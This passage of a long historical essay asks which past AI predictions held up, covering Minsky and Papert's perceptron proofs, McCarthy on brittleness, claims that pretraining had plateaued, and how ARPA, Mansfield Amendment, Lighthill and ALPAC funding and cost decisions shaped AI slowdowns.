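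McCarthy then pointed out that if someone tells Mycin a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks ended, because cholera causes severe diarrhoea that needs separate treatment. A physician would know this and look elsewhere for that part of the treatment, but Mycin had no means of detecting the omission.

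McCarthy's prediction was more careful than Lighthill's or Bar-Hillel's. He said that many important applications would require common sense, but he did not claim that all would. He pointed out that chess programs had none and that Mycin might be useful without it if the doctor supplied it. He gave no date and did not forecast a collapse. When the expert-system market collapsed a few years later, the cost of keeping the systems up to date mattered at least as much as their mistakes, so the collapse does not clearly support his diagnosis.

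The diagnosis held for as long as people built expert systems, but McCarthy's remedy did not work out. He wanted to write common sense down in formal logic. Ordinary logic has trouble with exceptions because adding a fact never cancels a conclusion, whereas people often drop a conclusion when they learn something new. McCarthy had developed a technique called circumscription that lets a program assume things are normal unless it has information to the contrary. A program could conclude that a bird can fly, then withdraw the conclusion on learning that the bird is a penguin.

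Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in the 1980s, was the most ambitious attempt to write down common sense. He estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Cyc has grown to 30 million rules but never fulfilled that vision, in part because building a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible.

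McCarthy also explained why he was not counting on learning. In *Common Sense Reasoning* (McCarthy, 1984), the last part of the lecture, a listener asked whether a program might need twenty years of experience to acquire common sense. McCarthy replied that programs had been learning from experience since the 1950s, but could learn only the best values for a set of numbers. Arthur Samuel's draughts program worked this way, and some kinds of good play were impossible under any setting of its numbers. McCarthy argued that a program could learn a new behaviour only if it could represent that behaviour, and that small changes in behaviour should need only small changes in the representation.

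Language models also learn by finding good values for a set of numbers, but they have billions of these numbers, arranged in many layers, so their settings can represent far more kinds of behaviour than Samuel's could. Backpropagation can improve that behaviour in small steps. McCarthy correctly stated what a learning program would need, but he did not foresee that a large enough set of adjustable numbers could provide it.

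This dealt with the first part of brittleness better than the second. A current language model can discuss subjects its developers never planned for, and if asked about cholera, it will recommend replacing lost fluids before it gets to antibiotics. But more than forty years after McCarthy's lecture, AI systems still do not reliably detect gaps in their knowledge. They still make things up, as with the apparently invented figures in the Deep Research paper that Marcus criticised.

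### Getting from an obstacle to a forecast

Naming an obstacle helped all three forecasters explain which programs would disappoint and why. An investor who had read McCarthy in 1984 would have known to test an expert system on cases slightly outside its manual, and a translation agency that had read Bar-Hillel would have kept its human editors.

Predictions went wrong when they moved from "this method cannot do it" to "it cannot be done". That inference assumes that no other method will be found, and evidence about the existing method gives very little support for that assumption. Sutherland made this point to Lighthill, writing that nobody could guarantee success, but nobody could prove it impossible either. Bar-Hillel made the inference when he wrote "altogether". McCarthy mostly avoided it, which is one reason his paper has held up so well.

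It helps if the forecaster also says what would remove the obstacle. Bar-Hillel's 1953 article is more useful in this respect than his famous proof, because in it he told readers to watch for cheap storage and for programs that learn. A reader who followed that advice would have taken notice around 1990, when translation programs began to learn from examples.

Describing an obstacle correctly does little to show how long it will last, unless someone can measure it. For chess, this was partly possible. With perfect pruning, looking one full move further ahead takes about 35 times as much computation. If computers double in speed every two years, they become 35 times faster in roughly ten years. A forecaster in 1973 could have used such figures to estimate when programs would reach a given search depth, but not how well they would play at that depth. Nobody could do a similar calculation for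 common sense, because nobody knew how much of it a program needed or how a program would acquire it.

The named mechanism can also be the wrong one. Taube named Gödel's theorem, which turned out not to prevent anything AI researchers were trying to build. McCarthy knew far more about chess programs than Lighthill did, but the obstacle he named, the programs' inability to recognise patterns, did not stop Deep Blue from beating the world champion. The three predictions here are also a sample biased towards successes. People still read them largely because they described real weaknesses, while many equally specific objections that came to nothing have probably been forgotten.

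## Did it help to name the method and the date?

Bar-Hillel went wrong when he generalized from the translation programs of his day to every program anyone might write. A prediction about a specific method avoids that generalization, and a date limits how long the prediction has to hold. The theorems that Minsky and Papert (1969) proved in *Perceptrons* about one narrow class of neural networks are still valid, but the short guess they added about a much wider class was wrong.

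### What Minsky and Papert proved

Perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. They generally found that the machines handled very simple problems well but got much worse as the tasks got harder, and that making them larger usually didn't help much. Minsky and Papert wanted to know which tasks suited perceptrons.

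A perceptron looks at a grid of points, some black and some white. Each of its fixed detectors checks certain points and gives 1 or 0. An output unit gives 1 if the weighted total of the results is above a threshold. For a picture X, the output is 1 exactly when

Σ αᵢφᵢ(X) > θ

where φᵢ is a detector, αᵢ is its weight and θ is the threshold. Training changes only the weights and the threshold.

With two points and one detector for each, this is the simple unit that cannot tell whether its two inputs differ, a function called exclusive-or. If the inputs are 0 or 1 and the weights are w₁ and w₂, the proof takes three lines:

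1. For inputs (0, 0) the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so θ ≥ 0.
2. For (1, 0) and (0, 1) the output must be 1, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ, which makes w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ.
3. But w₁ + w₂ is the total for (1, 1), so the unit gives 1 there too, where exclusive-or requires 0.

Researchers had known about this limit for years, and they knew a way round it. A network can include a hidden unit that switches on only when both inputs are 1 and connects to the output with a weight of −2. If the two inputs also connect directly to the output with weights of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5, the network gives the right answer for all four pairs of inputs.

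The book's more original results concern larger pictures. Minsky and Papert defined the *order* of a task as the number of points that a perceptron's most demanding detector has to check. Some tasks that look hard have a low order. Testing whether a figure is convex requires detectors that check only three points at a time, because a figure is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Parity, or whether the number of black points is odd or even, is the worst case, because at least one detector has to check every point. Each detector in Rosenblatt's Mark I could check at most 40 of its 400 points, so no choice of weights could have made the machine compute parity.

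Testing whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, is also very demanding. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, it takes detectors that each check many hundreds of points. If every detector covers only a small area, the task is impossible, and the proof uses the exclusive-or argument on a larger scale. Minsky and Papert drew a long figure in separate pieces that becomes connected if its left end or its right end is changed, but not both. Changing either end alone must therefore raise the total enough to pass the threshold. Because no detector covers both ends, changing both raises the total by the sum of the two amounts, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

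Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people cannot see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either. He also objected that perceptron researchers were more interested in networks with several layers, which these theorems did not cover.

### What they guessed

Minsky and Papert had no theorem about learning in those larger networks. They saw no reason to think that the virtues of the simple perceptron would carry over to versions with many layers, and their "intuitive judgment" was that the extension was "sterile". But they called confirming or rejecting this judgment an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might discover a powerful theorem about learning in such machines. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, called their judgment the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. They were certainly wrong, but that seems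 harsh, since they had asked other researchers to test it.

One multilayer network that researchers trained by backpropagation in the 1980s took 2,232 rounds to learn exclusive-or. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, asked whether to be more impressed that it had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly. In an expanded edition of *Perceptrons* that year, he and Minsky maintained that little of significance had changed since 1969. They expected backpropagation, which is now used to train language models, to fail on large problems because training would converge slowly, need extremely large weights or get stuck on poor solutions.

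Minsky never accepted that he had been wrong. In an interview for Web of Stories, he blamed a "false rumor" for the belief that neural networks had escaped the limits he and Papert had found. He was right that nobody had refuted the theorems, but a network can be good at translation without being good at parity or connectedness.

Papert's account suggests that he and Minsky should have had little confidence in the guess. They had worked on perceptrons for years and were exceptionally well placed to judge what the machines could do, yet they sometimes took years to prove a hunch or discover that it was seriously flawed. If their intuition was unreliable for the simplest networks, it was weak evidence about more complicated ones. Many readers treated the book as proof that all neural networks were a dead end, although more than half of it is about what perceptrons can do. Papert blamed this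 on the field's habit of looking for one universal mechanism, but he admitted there had been "some hostility" behind the research.

Naming a method was not enough, since the guess about networks with many layers named one too. The theorems covered every possible choice of weights, so no later discovery could overturn them. The guess was a forecast of other people's research, because it would hold only if nobody found a good way to train several layers.

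### When a method stalls but the field does not

The same gap separates method-specific predictions from field-wide ones. If AI can stall only when its leading method does, then

P(field stalls) = P(method stalls) × P(no substitute arrives in time, given that the method stalls)

Suppose a forecaster is 70 percent sure that the leading method will stall and sees a 30 percent chance that no substitute will arrive in time. The chance that the whole field stalls is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the forecaster would be wrong to predict a field-wide stall even if their confidence about the method is justified.

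The chance of finding no substitute must be estimated given that the method stalls, because the two events can share a cause. A shortage of chips or money might stop both the leading method and its possible substitutes. If that raised the chance of finding no substitute to 80 percent, the chance of a field-wide stall would be 56 percent. But a stall also frees people to try something else. In 1966 the neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of funding without having found a way to train more than one layer. Its researchers hired a former student of Minsky's, learned Lisp from him and began building Shakey, a mobile robot controlled by symbolic programs.

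"In time" also needs a definition. If a substitute is equally likely to turn up at any moment and the average wait is ten years, the chance that none has arrived after t years is e<sup>−t/10</sup>, which is 82 percent after two years and 37 percent after ten. If the method has a 70 percent chance of stalling, the chance of a stall lasting at least two years is about 57 percent, and the chance of one lasting at least ten is about 26 percent.

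The actual waits have varied enormously.

| Method that stalled | When | What replaced or extended it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer neural networks | Mid-1960s | Networks with several layers, trained by backpropagation from the mid-1980s | About 20 years |
| Rule-based machine translation | 1966 | Statistical translation, from about 1990 | About 25 years |
| General-purpose search | By 1973 | Expert systems, a commercial success in the early 1980s | Under 10 years |
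| Expert systems | From 1987 | Deep learning, in the 2010s | About 25 years |
| Larger pretraining runs (by press accounts) | 2024 | Reasoning models, from September 2024 | Almost none |

These figures depend on what counts as an arrival. The wait for neural networks was well under ten years if it ended with Werbos's unnoticed work in 1971, but more than forty if it ended with their dominance of AI in the 2010s. The expert system Dendral was already working when Lighthill criticised general-purpose search. Work on neural networks was under way before the market for expert systems collapsed, but researchers pursued it under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the leading AI textbook of the period never mentioned neural networks, and that between 1995 and 2010 nobody won a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work in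 AI. To predict how long the slump would last, a forecaster would have had to look outside what people then called AI.

The twenty-year wait for neural networks to recover also involved only one method. AI as a whole did not have to wait in the 1960s, because symbolic programs were already the main alternative. Anyone who had predicted that the whole field would stall because perceptrons were failing would have been wrong within months.

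### Pretraining in late 2024

The press accounts of diminishing returns from pretraining appeared in November 2024. OpenAI employees told The Information that Orion, the company's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might not beat earlier models at programming. Hu and Tong (2024), in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, reported for Reuters that researchers at major laboratories had run into delays and disappointing results while trying to outperform GPT-4. A large training run could cost tens of millions of dollars and last for months, and researchers might not know until the end how good the model was. Researchers had also used up the easily accessible data, and power shortages had held up training.

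Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of larger models, told Hu and Tong that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The claim served his interests, because he had left OpenAI that year to found Safe Superintelligence, which had far less money than its rivals for giant training runs. But it also went against the approach that had made his reputation, so it is more credible than the same claim from a lifelong sceptic.

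He went further in December, in a talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. He argued that computing power keeps growing, through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters of machines, but that data does not, because there is only one internet. He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said it had peaked. Low (2024) adds that he thought existing data could still take AI further.

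This prediction specifies a method, a cause and a level of confidence, which is more than most do. It gives no date, even in the longer extract in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. The phrase "as we know it" is also loose enough that any large change to pretraining could count as its end. But Sutskever did not extend his prediction from pretraining to AI as a whole. He mentioned agents, synthetic data (training material that models generate themselves) and OpenAI's o1 as possible successors, as Clark (2024) noted. He also expected superintelligence eventually, though he declined to say how or when.

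One of those successors, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was already in use. OpenAI had made it by further training a model like GPT-4, and had released an early version in September, two months before the press reports. To illustrate the value of extra thinking time, Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer. Sam Altman said in early November that OpenAI would concentrate on o1 and its successors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder predicts a new AI age of discovery*. Hu and Tong's sources said that Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were developing their own versions.

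The lag was so short partly because laboratories could build reasoning models from the pretrained models they already had, with the same researchers and the same kinds of chips. Backpropagation had no such advantages in 1969. One case does not show that future lags will be short, and some people have predicted since 2025 that reinforcement learning will stall too.

Sceptics took the news about pretraining as a sign that deep learning was hitting a wall. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* replied that pretraining was only one part of AI development and that it was too early to doubt rapid progress. The reasoning models of the next two years showed that it was right.

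Sutskever's claim about pretraining itself is harder to judge, because companies rarely publish how much of an improvement came from each stage of training, and he never defined how small the gains would have to be to count as a plateau. He also changed his dates for the age of scaling. He told Reuters that it was the 2010s, but a year later he placed it between 2020 and 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*.

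### Did dates make predictions more accurate?

Some of the most precisely dated predictions in AI were wrong. Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and McCarthy bet that one would beat the chess player David Levy by 1978. McCarthy's description of brittleness, which didn't include a date, has held up well.

A deadline makes it safer to say that a method cannot do something, but riskier to say that AI will stall. If Minsky and Papert had written that networks with many layers would prove sterile for the next ten years, they would have been right, at least about research that anyone noticed. Shannon put a time limit of this kind on his forecast about imitating neurons, and he was right.

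One prediction about the whole field was fairly accurate even though it included a date. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for five years ahead, in which AI companies failed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Much of this happened roughly on time. But McDermott had called the scenario unlikely, so he deserves more credit for warning of it than for forecasting it.

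Predictions with dates can be graded, as in Brooks's yearly scorecards. Setting a date may also make a prediction more accurate, because choosing a year requires thinking about how soon a substitute could arrive. These cases are too few to show whether this happens, and people who give dates may simply be more careful to begin with.

### Is a narrow prediction just a safer one?

Method-specific predictions have an advantage that doesn't depend on the forecaster's insight. If the whole field can stall only when its leading method does, the prediction about the method is at least as likely to come true as the one about the field. In the example above, the chances were 70 percent for the method and 21 percent for the field. A forecaster could build an excellent record by narrowing every claim until it was almost certain. The exclusive-or theorem is completely certain, but a funder in 1969 could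 learn very little from it about whether to support research on neural networks.

In information theory, a prediction that comes true conveys log₂(1/p) bits of information, where p is the probability people gave it beforehand. A prediction that everyone thought 95 percent likely conveys about 0.07 bits, while one they thought 5 percent likely conveys 4.3. A narrow prediction can therefore be very informative if it contradicts what most people believe. The claim that pretraining had plateaued was narrow but risky, because for two years before November 2024 technology companies had publicly maintained that more data and computing power would keep producing better models.

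Naming the method also made a prediction more useful to people with decisions to make. Sonya Huang, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, told Hu and Tong that the industry would move from massive pretraining clusters towards data centres for running models. Nvidia dominated the market for training chips but could face more competition in chips for running models. An investor could act on this without predicting whether AI as a whole would stall. A prediction about the whole field would have been more useful only if the forecaster had evidence that no substitute for scaling up pretraining was coming, and in late 2024 the evidence suggested that one was.

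This defence works only for people who narrow their claims in advance. Marcus's prediction became more accurate when he went from doubting deep learning to doubting "pure scaling", but the change didn't help anyone who had acted on the broader version in 2022.

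## Were past slowdowns caused by cuts in government funding?

In all four of the slowdowns in the usual histories of AI, public funders withdrew money or attached stricter terms to it. If the funders caused the slowdowns, anyone hoping to predict one should have studied budgets rather than AI programs. AI looked vulnerable to funding cuts because, as Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM, a handful of laboratories did most of the early work, needed large and expensive computers, and for decades produced little that could attract a commercial sponsor.

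### How ARPA chose whom to fund

Most of the American money came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which became DARPA in 1972. Its computing office opened in 1962 under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. The office held no formal competitions and did not ask for specific results. Its managers chose people they thought were good and often approached them first. A manager might phone a researcher and ask if they wanted to do a project, according to a history quoted by the Good Science Project. Edward Feigenbaum, who later led the work on Dendral at Stanford, was teaching at Berkeley when Licklider came to see him about setting up an AI project. Feigenbaum told William Aspray in an interview that he had known Licklider only through his writings on psychology.

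ARPA's funders and the researchers they funded were a small, overlapping group. Licklider taught at MIT before joining ARPA, where he gave MIT a lot of money. He then returned to MIT to run the project he had funded, and later went back to ARPA for a second term. The project, which worked on sharing one computer among many users, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council. By some accounts, ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined.

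The system worked well for a long time, and also produced computer graphics and the network that grew into the internet. But nobody had specified what the AI money was supposed to achieve, so when a new director asked what it had achieved, the researchers had no agreed results to point to.

### The Mansfield Amendment

Histories often blame AI's first funding squeeze on a law that restricted military research, but they disagree about its date. Haigh puts it in 1973 and the National Research Council in 1969. The statutes support the earlier date. On 19 November 1969 Congress passed *Public Law 91-121* (1969). Section 203, known as the Mansfield Amendment, barred the Defense Department from using that year's money for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Less than a year later Congress loosened the test in *Public Law 91-441* (1970),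 which required only a "potential relationship" to a military function and let the Secretary of Defense decide whether research had one. The pressure that AI researchers felt in the mid-1970s therefore came after Congress had relaxed the rule.

In remarks that Physics Today printed in 1970, Senator Mike Mansfield complained that the military was about to give universities $311 million for basic research, while the National Science Foundation, the civilian agency for such work, would give them $277 million. His complaint was about scientists having to depend on the armed forces for so much of their funding, not about AI.

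The General Accounting Office, which audits government spending for Congress, checked how the Defense Department had applied the law. The armed services had reviewed about 6,600 projects and disqualified 434, according to GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*. The disqualified projects accounted for $8.8 million, or about 2 percent of that year's research budget. With no common guidance, officials made some odd decisions. The Air Force disqualified 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects. The Navy gave up a 14-year study of tooth decay because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit.

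ARPA did not disqualify any of its projects. Its director told Congress that he had already steered the agency towards military needs in 1967 and 1968. The auditors were not entirely convinced, and questioned a $9.6 million project to build computer tools for behavioural scientists. But even if ARPA judged its own projects too leniently, the law did not reduce funding for its AI laboratories in the first year.

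The law did require ARPA to write down a military purpose for every project, and no audit could include the proposals that researchers decided not to send. The law probably affected what AI researchers had to promise more than how much funding they received.

### A new director in 1975

The stronger pressure came from inside ARPA. In April 1975 Licklider, who was again running its computing office, sent an "Easter Message" to the researchers he funded. It survives in SAILDART (1975), an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. He warned them that George Heilmeier, ARPA's new director, wanted to know who in the Defense Department needed each piece of research and would pay for it now.

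ARPA had spent more than $50 million on AI in just over ten years. Licklider wrote that when directors asked what the country's defences had gained from it, most people answered "I don't know" or even "nothing". His office pointed to programming techniques from AI research and to expert systems such as Dendral and Mycin. He thought the administrators really wanted to see intelligent weapons.

Heilmeier decided that ARPA would stop funding AI as open-ended research. Laboratories would test their methods on military problems, such as reading Morse code through noise, and other agencies would take over more of the basic research. During the transition, some contracts would run for only about six more months. ARPA did not plan to cut its total AI budget for the time being, but the budget had to cover applications as well. American prices also rose by about 9 percent in 1975, so a level budget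 bought less. A laboratory used to following its own interests could therefore lose a good deal of freedom even if ARPA's total stayed the same.

According to *AI Evolution*, an essay in Technology's Stories, ARPA "sobered up" and began to cut AI funding when the promised thinking machines failed to appear. Licklider's message supports part of this, since the disappointment he described was real. But Heilmeier was asking about military usefulness, which is different from technical progress, and he asked the same question about other fields. He was not yet convinced of the value of packet communications, the technology behind the internet, so his doubts were a poor guide to which technologies would stall.

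### The politics of the Lighthill report

The British cuts had a narrower target, Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. It was the country's most important centre for AI and depended on the Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science. According to Haigh, the council wanted James Lighthill's report to justify cutting off Michie's funding, while McCarthy wrote more neutrally that the report was meant to help the council decide on funding requests. Archival evidence supports something close to Haigh's version. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows from Lighthill's papers that the council steered him before he began work on the report, which appeared to be independent. The council was also worried about costs, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025).

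Agar argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Apart from his technical argument about combinatorial explosion, this belief helps explain why he accepted work on automation and on the brain but rejected the "bridge" between them. He may have borrowed the three-part scheme from Michie, who had drawn the field as a dumbbell in an earlier report for the same council, with a question mark on the bridge joining the two ends.

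The AI group also faced resentment within Edinburgh from departments with heavy teaching loads, because it had so many talented people, so much publicity and so few students to teach. In 1982 Lighthill wrote that AI in Edinburgh had flourished after his report, while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Lighthill regarded the change of leadership as one of the report's benefits.

The council's later behaviour also suggests that more than technical judgment was involved. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, wrote in 1973 that he basically agreed with Lighthill. In October 1982 he and a colleague reviewed British AI research and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. By then expert systems had made AI look more useful, but general-purpose programs still had the difficulties Lighthill had described.

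According to many histories, Lighthill's report also frightened American funders. Haigh considers this unproven. In his long account of the pressures on his office in 1975, Licklider blames Heilmeier, military administrators and Congress, but not Lighthill.

### Did AI shrink in the 1970s?

Haigh doubts that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which almost tripled in the five years after Lighthill's report. It grew by about 23 percent a year, up from roughly 19 percent between 1969 and 1973. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. Haigh also found that books used the phrase "artificial intelligence" more and more often through the decade. The main international AI conference had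 nearly 1,000 registered participants in 1977.

These figures count interested people, and joining a society costs little, so research money per person could have fallen while membership tripled. But the figures rule out a winter in which people lost interest in AI and left. Military interest also survived. In 1981, a panel of civilian advisers to the Defense Department ranked AI second among the technologies most likely to transform defence in the 1990s, according to War on the Rocks.

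Haigh suggests that the story of a general AI winter came from a few elite laboratories. They had enjoyed ARPA's easiest terms, so they noticed the change most, and their researchers and graduates gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. If he is right, a forecaster who predicted in 1973 that AI would lose funding should get credit for being right about Britain and partial credit for the elite American laboratories, but no credit for the field as a whole.

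### Strategic Computing

Public funding for AI next surged because governments feared competition from Japan. In the early 1980s Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project to build computers that people could use in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the US government invested heavily in expert systems. Britain responded with the Alvey programme and the European Community with ESPRIT. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years.

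DARPA promised Congress three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes them as the programme's guiding goals. All three needed expert systems much larger and faster than any that existed. According to a history of the programme quoted in Gwern's essay *ARPA and SCI*, existing systems ran about 2,000 rules at 50 to 100 rules a second, and DARPA wanted 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second.

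Faster chips could help with the speed, but people still had to write the rules. Mycin's 475 rules had taken 20 person-years. At that pace 30,000 rules would take

20 × 30,000 / 475 ≈ 1,260 person-years

and the rules would also have to work together. DARPA hired two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to build general tools that would make this practical. The faster computers arrived, but the general expert system did not.

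The vehicle had different problems. It weighed eight tons, and its builder, Martin Marietta, tested it on a road in Colorado. Tree shadows, patches of new asphalt, and low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the road confused its vision system. When engineers added a mount that turned the camera when the road curved, the vehicle veered from side to side until it ran off the road.

The terms of DARPA's funding contributed to the technical failure, because the company had to meet a schedule of public demonstrations. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, call part of their chapter on the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". In passages that Gwern quotes, they describe how the company concentrated on passing each milestone at the expense of more general abilities. For example, one method for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a car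 park.

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in 1987. He was pessimistic about expert systems and ended the contracts with IntelliCorp and Teknowledge. DARPA also abandoned the vehicle at the end of that year. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, lists budget cuts under President Reagan as another reason for scaling the programme back. DARPA then shifted its attention to supercomputers for numerical calculation.

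The federal totals for AI research imply that Strategic Computing's share rose 25 percent, from $92 million in 1987 to $115 million in 1988, although an archived version of Wikipedia's article *AI winter* dates the end of new AI spending under the programme to 1988. Budgets lag behind decisions, so Schwartz's cuts may have shown up only later. The totals would have made the field look healthy in the year after DARPA gave up on its best-known AI project.

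### Technical failure or politics?

Most accounts of these slowdowns name both political and technical causes. One way to separate the two is to look for cases in which the politics was the same but the technical results differed, or the reverse.

The Mansfield Amendment is the clearest case of cuts made for political reasons. It applied to every military research programme, but the Air Force dropped nearly all its nuclear physics while ARPA kept all its AI. The cuts depended on who reviewed the projects and how each reviewer understood the requirement for a "direct and apparent" relationship to a military function, so they are not evidence that nuclear physics had stalled.

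Strategic Computing gives the best evidence for technical causes, because DARPA ran its projects under the same budget pressures but kept some and dropped others. It continued to fund speech recognition into the late 1990s after that work went well, and dropped the vehicle and the general expert system, which did badly. Gwern concludes that the managers' quarrels and reorganisations hardly mattered, because the computers of the 1980s were far too slow and the methods could not have used more computing power anyway. Roland and Shiman, who began by stressing people and institutions, came to much the same view. This explanation is persuasive for the two dropped projects, but it does not explain why DARPA lost interest in AI more generally, since expert systems also had successes. One planning program that grew out of Strategic Computing helped with logistics in the 1991 Gulf War and reportedly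 saved the military more than the whole initiative had cost.

By contrast, DARPA declined to continue its first speech recognition programme in 1976 even though Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon, had come closest to the original targets and may have exceeded them. Nobody had agreed in advance how to test it. When DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984, it agreed on the tests with researchers beforehand and held evaluations every year. Funders react to what they believe about progress, and in 1976 DARPA was probably too pessimistic.

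Haigh cites research showing that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when both were supposedly collapsing. Korean researchers had not solved the brittleness of expert systems, so if that limitation had been enough to make governments stop funding AI, South Korea's should have stopped too. The case is only suggestive, because South Korea may simply have been catching up from a low base, but it suggests that technical problems alone do not determine a country's AI funding.

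In the 1970s, the British funder had doubts before it commissioned the report, and the legal restrictions in the United States grew out of the Vietnam War. Serious research continued in both countries. These events do not match the archived Wikipedia article's description of an AI winter as a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers spreads to the press, leads to severe cuts and finally ends serious research. Politics usually determined when funders reviewed AI and what they asked, while the state of the technology affected how well researchers could answer.

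### Did anyone forecast the cuts from the structure of funding?

The Harvard Crimson made a good forecast about the Mansfield Amendment in November 1969. *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969) reported that the bill would, "but probably won't", end most of the Defense Department's research grants at Harvard. The writer expected that officials would not apply the wording strictly, and the national figure of 2 percent fits that judgment. But this was a forecast that a cut would *not* be large.

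An unsigned planning outline in the same Stanford file as Licklider's message comes closest to a warning based on the structure of funding. The outline said it was "not sound" for AI to get such a large share of its support from ARPA, and gave 75 percent as a guess. It correctly identified the weakness, but it did not predict a cut or give a date, and by then Heilmeier was already changing the terms.

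Simple arithmetic shows why the structure alone makes a poor forecast. Suppose a funder that supplies 75 percent of a field's money has a 10 percent chance of withdrawing in any given year. If three independent funders with the same risk supplied 25 percent each, the chance of losing all three in one year would be only

0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

although the chance of losing at least one would rise to 27 percent. Relying on a single funder makes a disaster a hundred times more likely, but someone who predicts it every January will still be wrong nine years out of ten. Funders are not fully independent either. The Mansfield Amendment applied to the Army, Navy, Air Force and ARPA at the same time.

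ARPA began to dominate AI funding in the early 1960s. Anyone who had predicted a cut from that dominance alone would have raised *false alarms*, predictions whose period passes without a stall, for more than a decade. Drew McDermott could date his 1984 worst case because he tied it to an event, the possible failure of Strategic Computing's vehicles.

People close to a funder can also bring about what they predict. In 1986 Lighthill gave an interview that was headlined "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast". He can claim credit for some of his technical judgments, but hardly for predicting the shortage of money in British AI, because his own report had helped cause it.

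Licklider made the most useful forecast, though he gave very little notice. He expected delays to basic research, a flat or declining budget until his office proved its worth to the military, and a lasting shift towards applications. He based this on meetings with Heilmeier, the last one two days before he sent the message. An outsider who knew only that ARPA paid for most American AI research could not have known any of this.

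## Were the accurate predictions about business rather than ability?

Licklider based his 1975 warning on what a customer wanted, not on what computers could do. A forecaster who studies costs and customers can predict a slump without deciding how capable machines will become, and several of the best forecasts of AI busts used this approach. But people who studied the business side also made some poor forecasts, both pessimistic and optimistic.

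### What a machine translation cost

Much of ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) is about prices. The committee imagined a government office with 50 analysts who needed 11 million words of Russian translated each year, and estimated what each method would cost.

| Way of translating | Yearly cost | Quality, in ALPAC's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | $440,000 | Good |
| Machine output corrected by people | $400,000 | Fair |
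| Commercial contractors | $350,000 | Fair to good |
| Human translators with computer-made glossaries | $310,000 | Excellent |
| Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS) | $240,000 | Fair |
| Uncorrected machine output | At least $80,000 | Unsatisfactory |

JPRS was a government bureau that sent texts to specialists who translated part-time at home. It promised 50 pages in 15 days. The Air Force's machine translation centre took an average of 109 days to process a document, and ALPAC wondered why the Air Force paid more for machine translation than JPRS would have charged for better and faster work.

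The computer accounted for only about $3 of the $36 that the centre spent on every 1,000 Russian words. Correcting the output took 31 percent of the money, and assembling the finished pages, with their figures and equations, took 40 percent. Free computing would have lowered the price only to about $33, compared with the equivalent of $21.60 at JPRS, although Yngve had told the committee that rapid improvements in computers would make automatic translation economical once it was possible. Translation would still have cost about $25 if the output had needed no correction, so better programs could not have overturned ALPAC's price comparison without a cheaper way to produce the pages.

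Uncorrected output was harder to dismiss because it was so cheap. ALPAC argued that readers would lose the savings in wasted time, and wrote the saving per 1,000 words as

S = C<sub>H</sub> − C<sub>M</sub> − WN(T<sub>M</sub> − T<sub>H</sub>)

Here C<sub>H</sub> and C<sub>M</sub> are the costs of human and machine translation, W is the cost of an hour of a reader's time, N is the number of readers, and T<sub>M</sub> and T<sub>H</sub> are the hours it takes to read 1,000 words of each kind. ALPAC's figures give

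S = 21.60 − 7.63 − 10N(0.16 − 0.08) = 13.97 − 0.80N

The machine therefore saves money when a translation has up to 17 readers and loses money when it has 18 or more. One agency made 175 copies of most of its translations. With 175 readers, the loss is $126 per 1,000 words.

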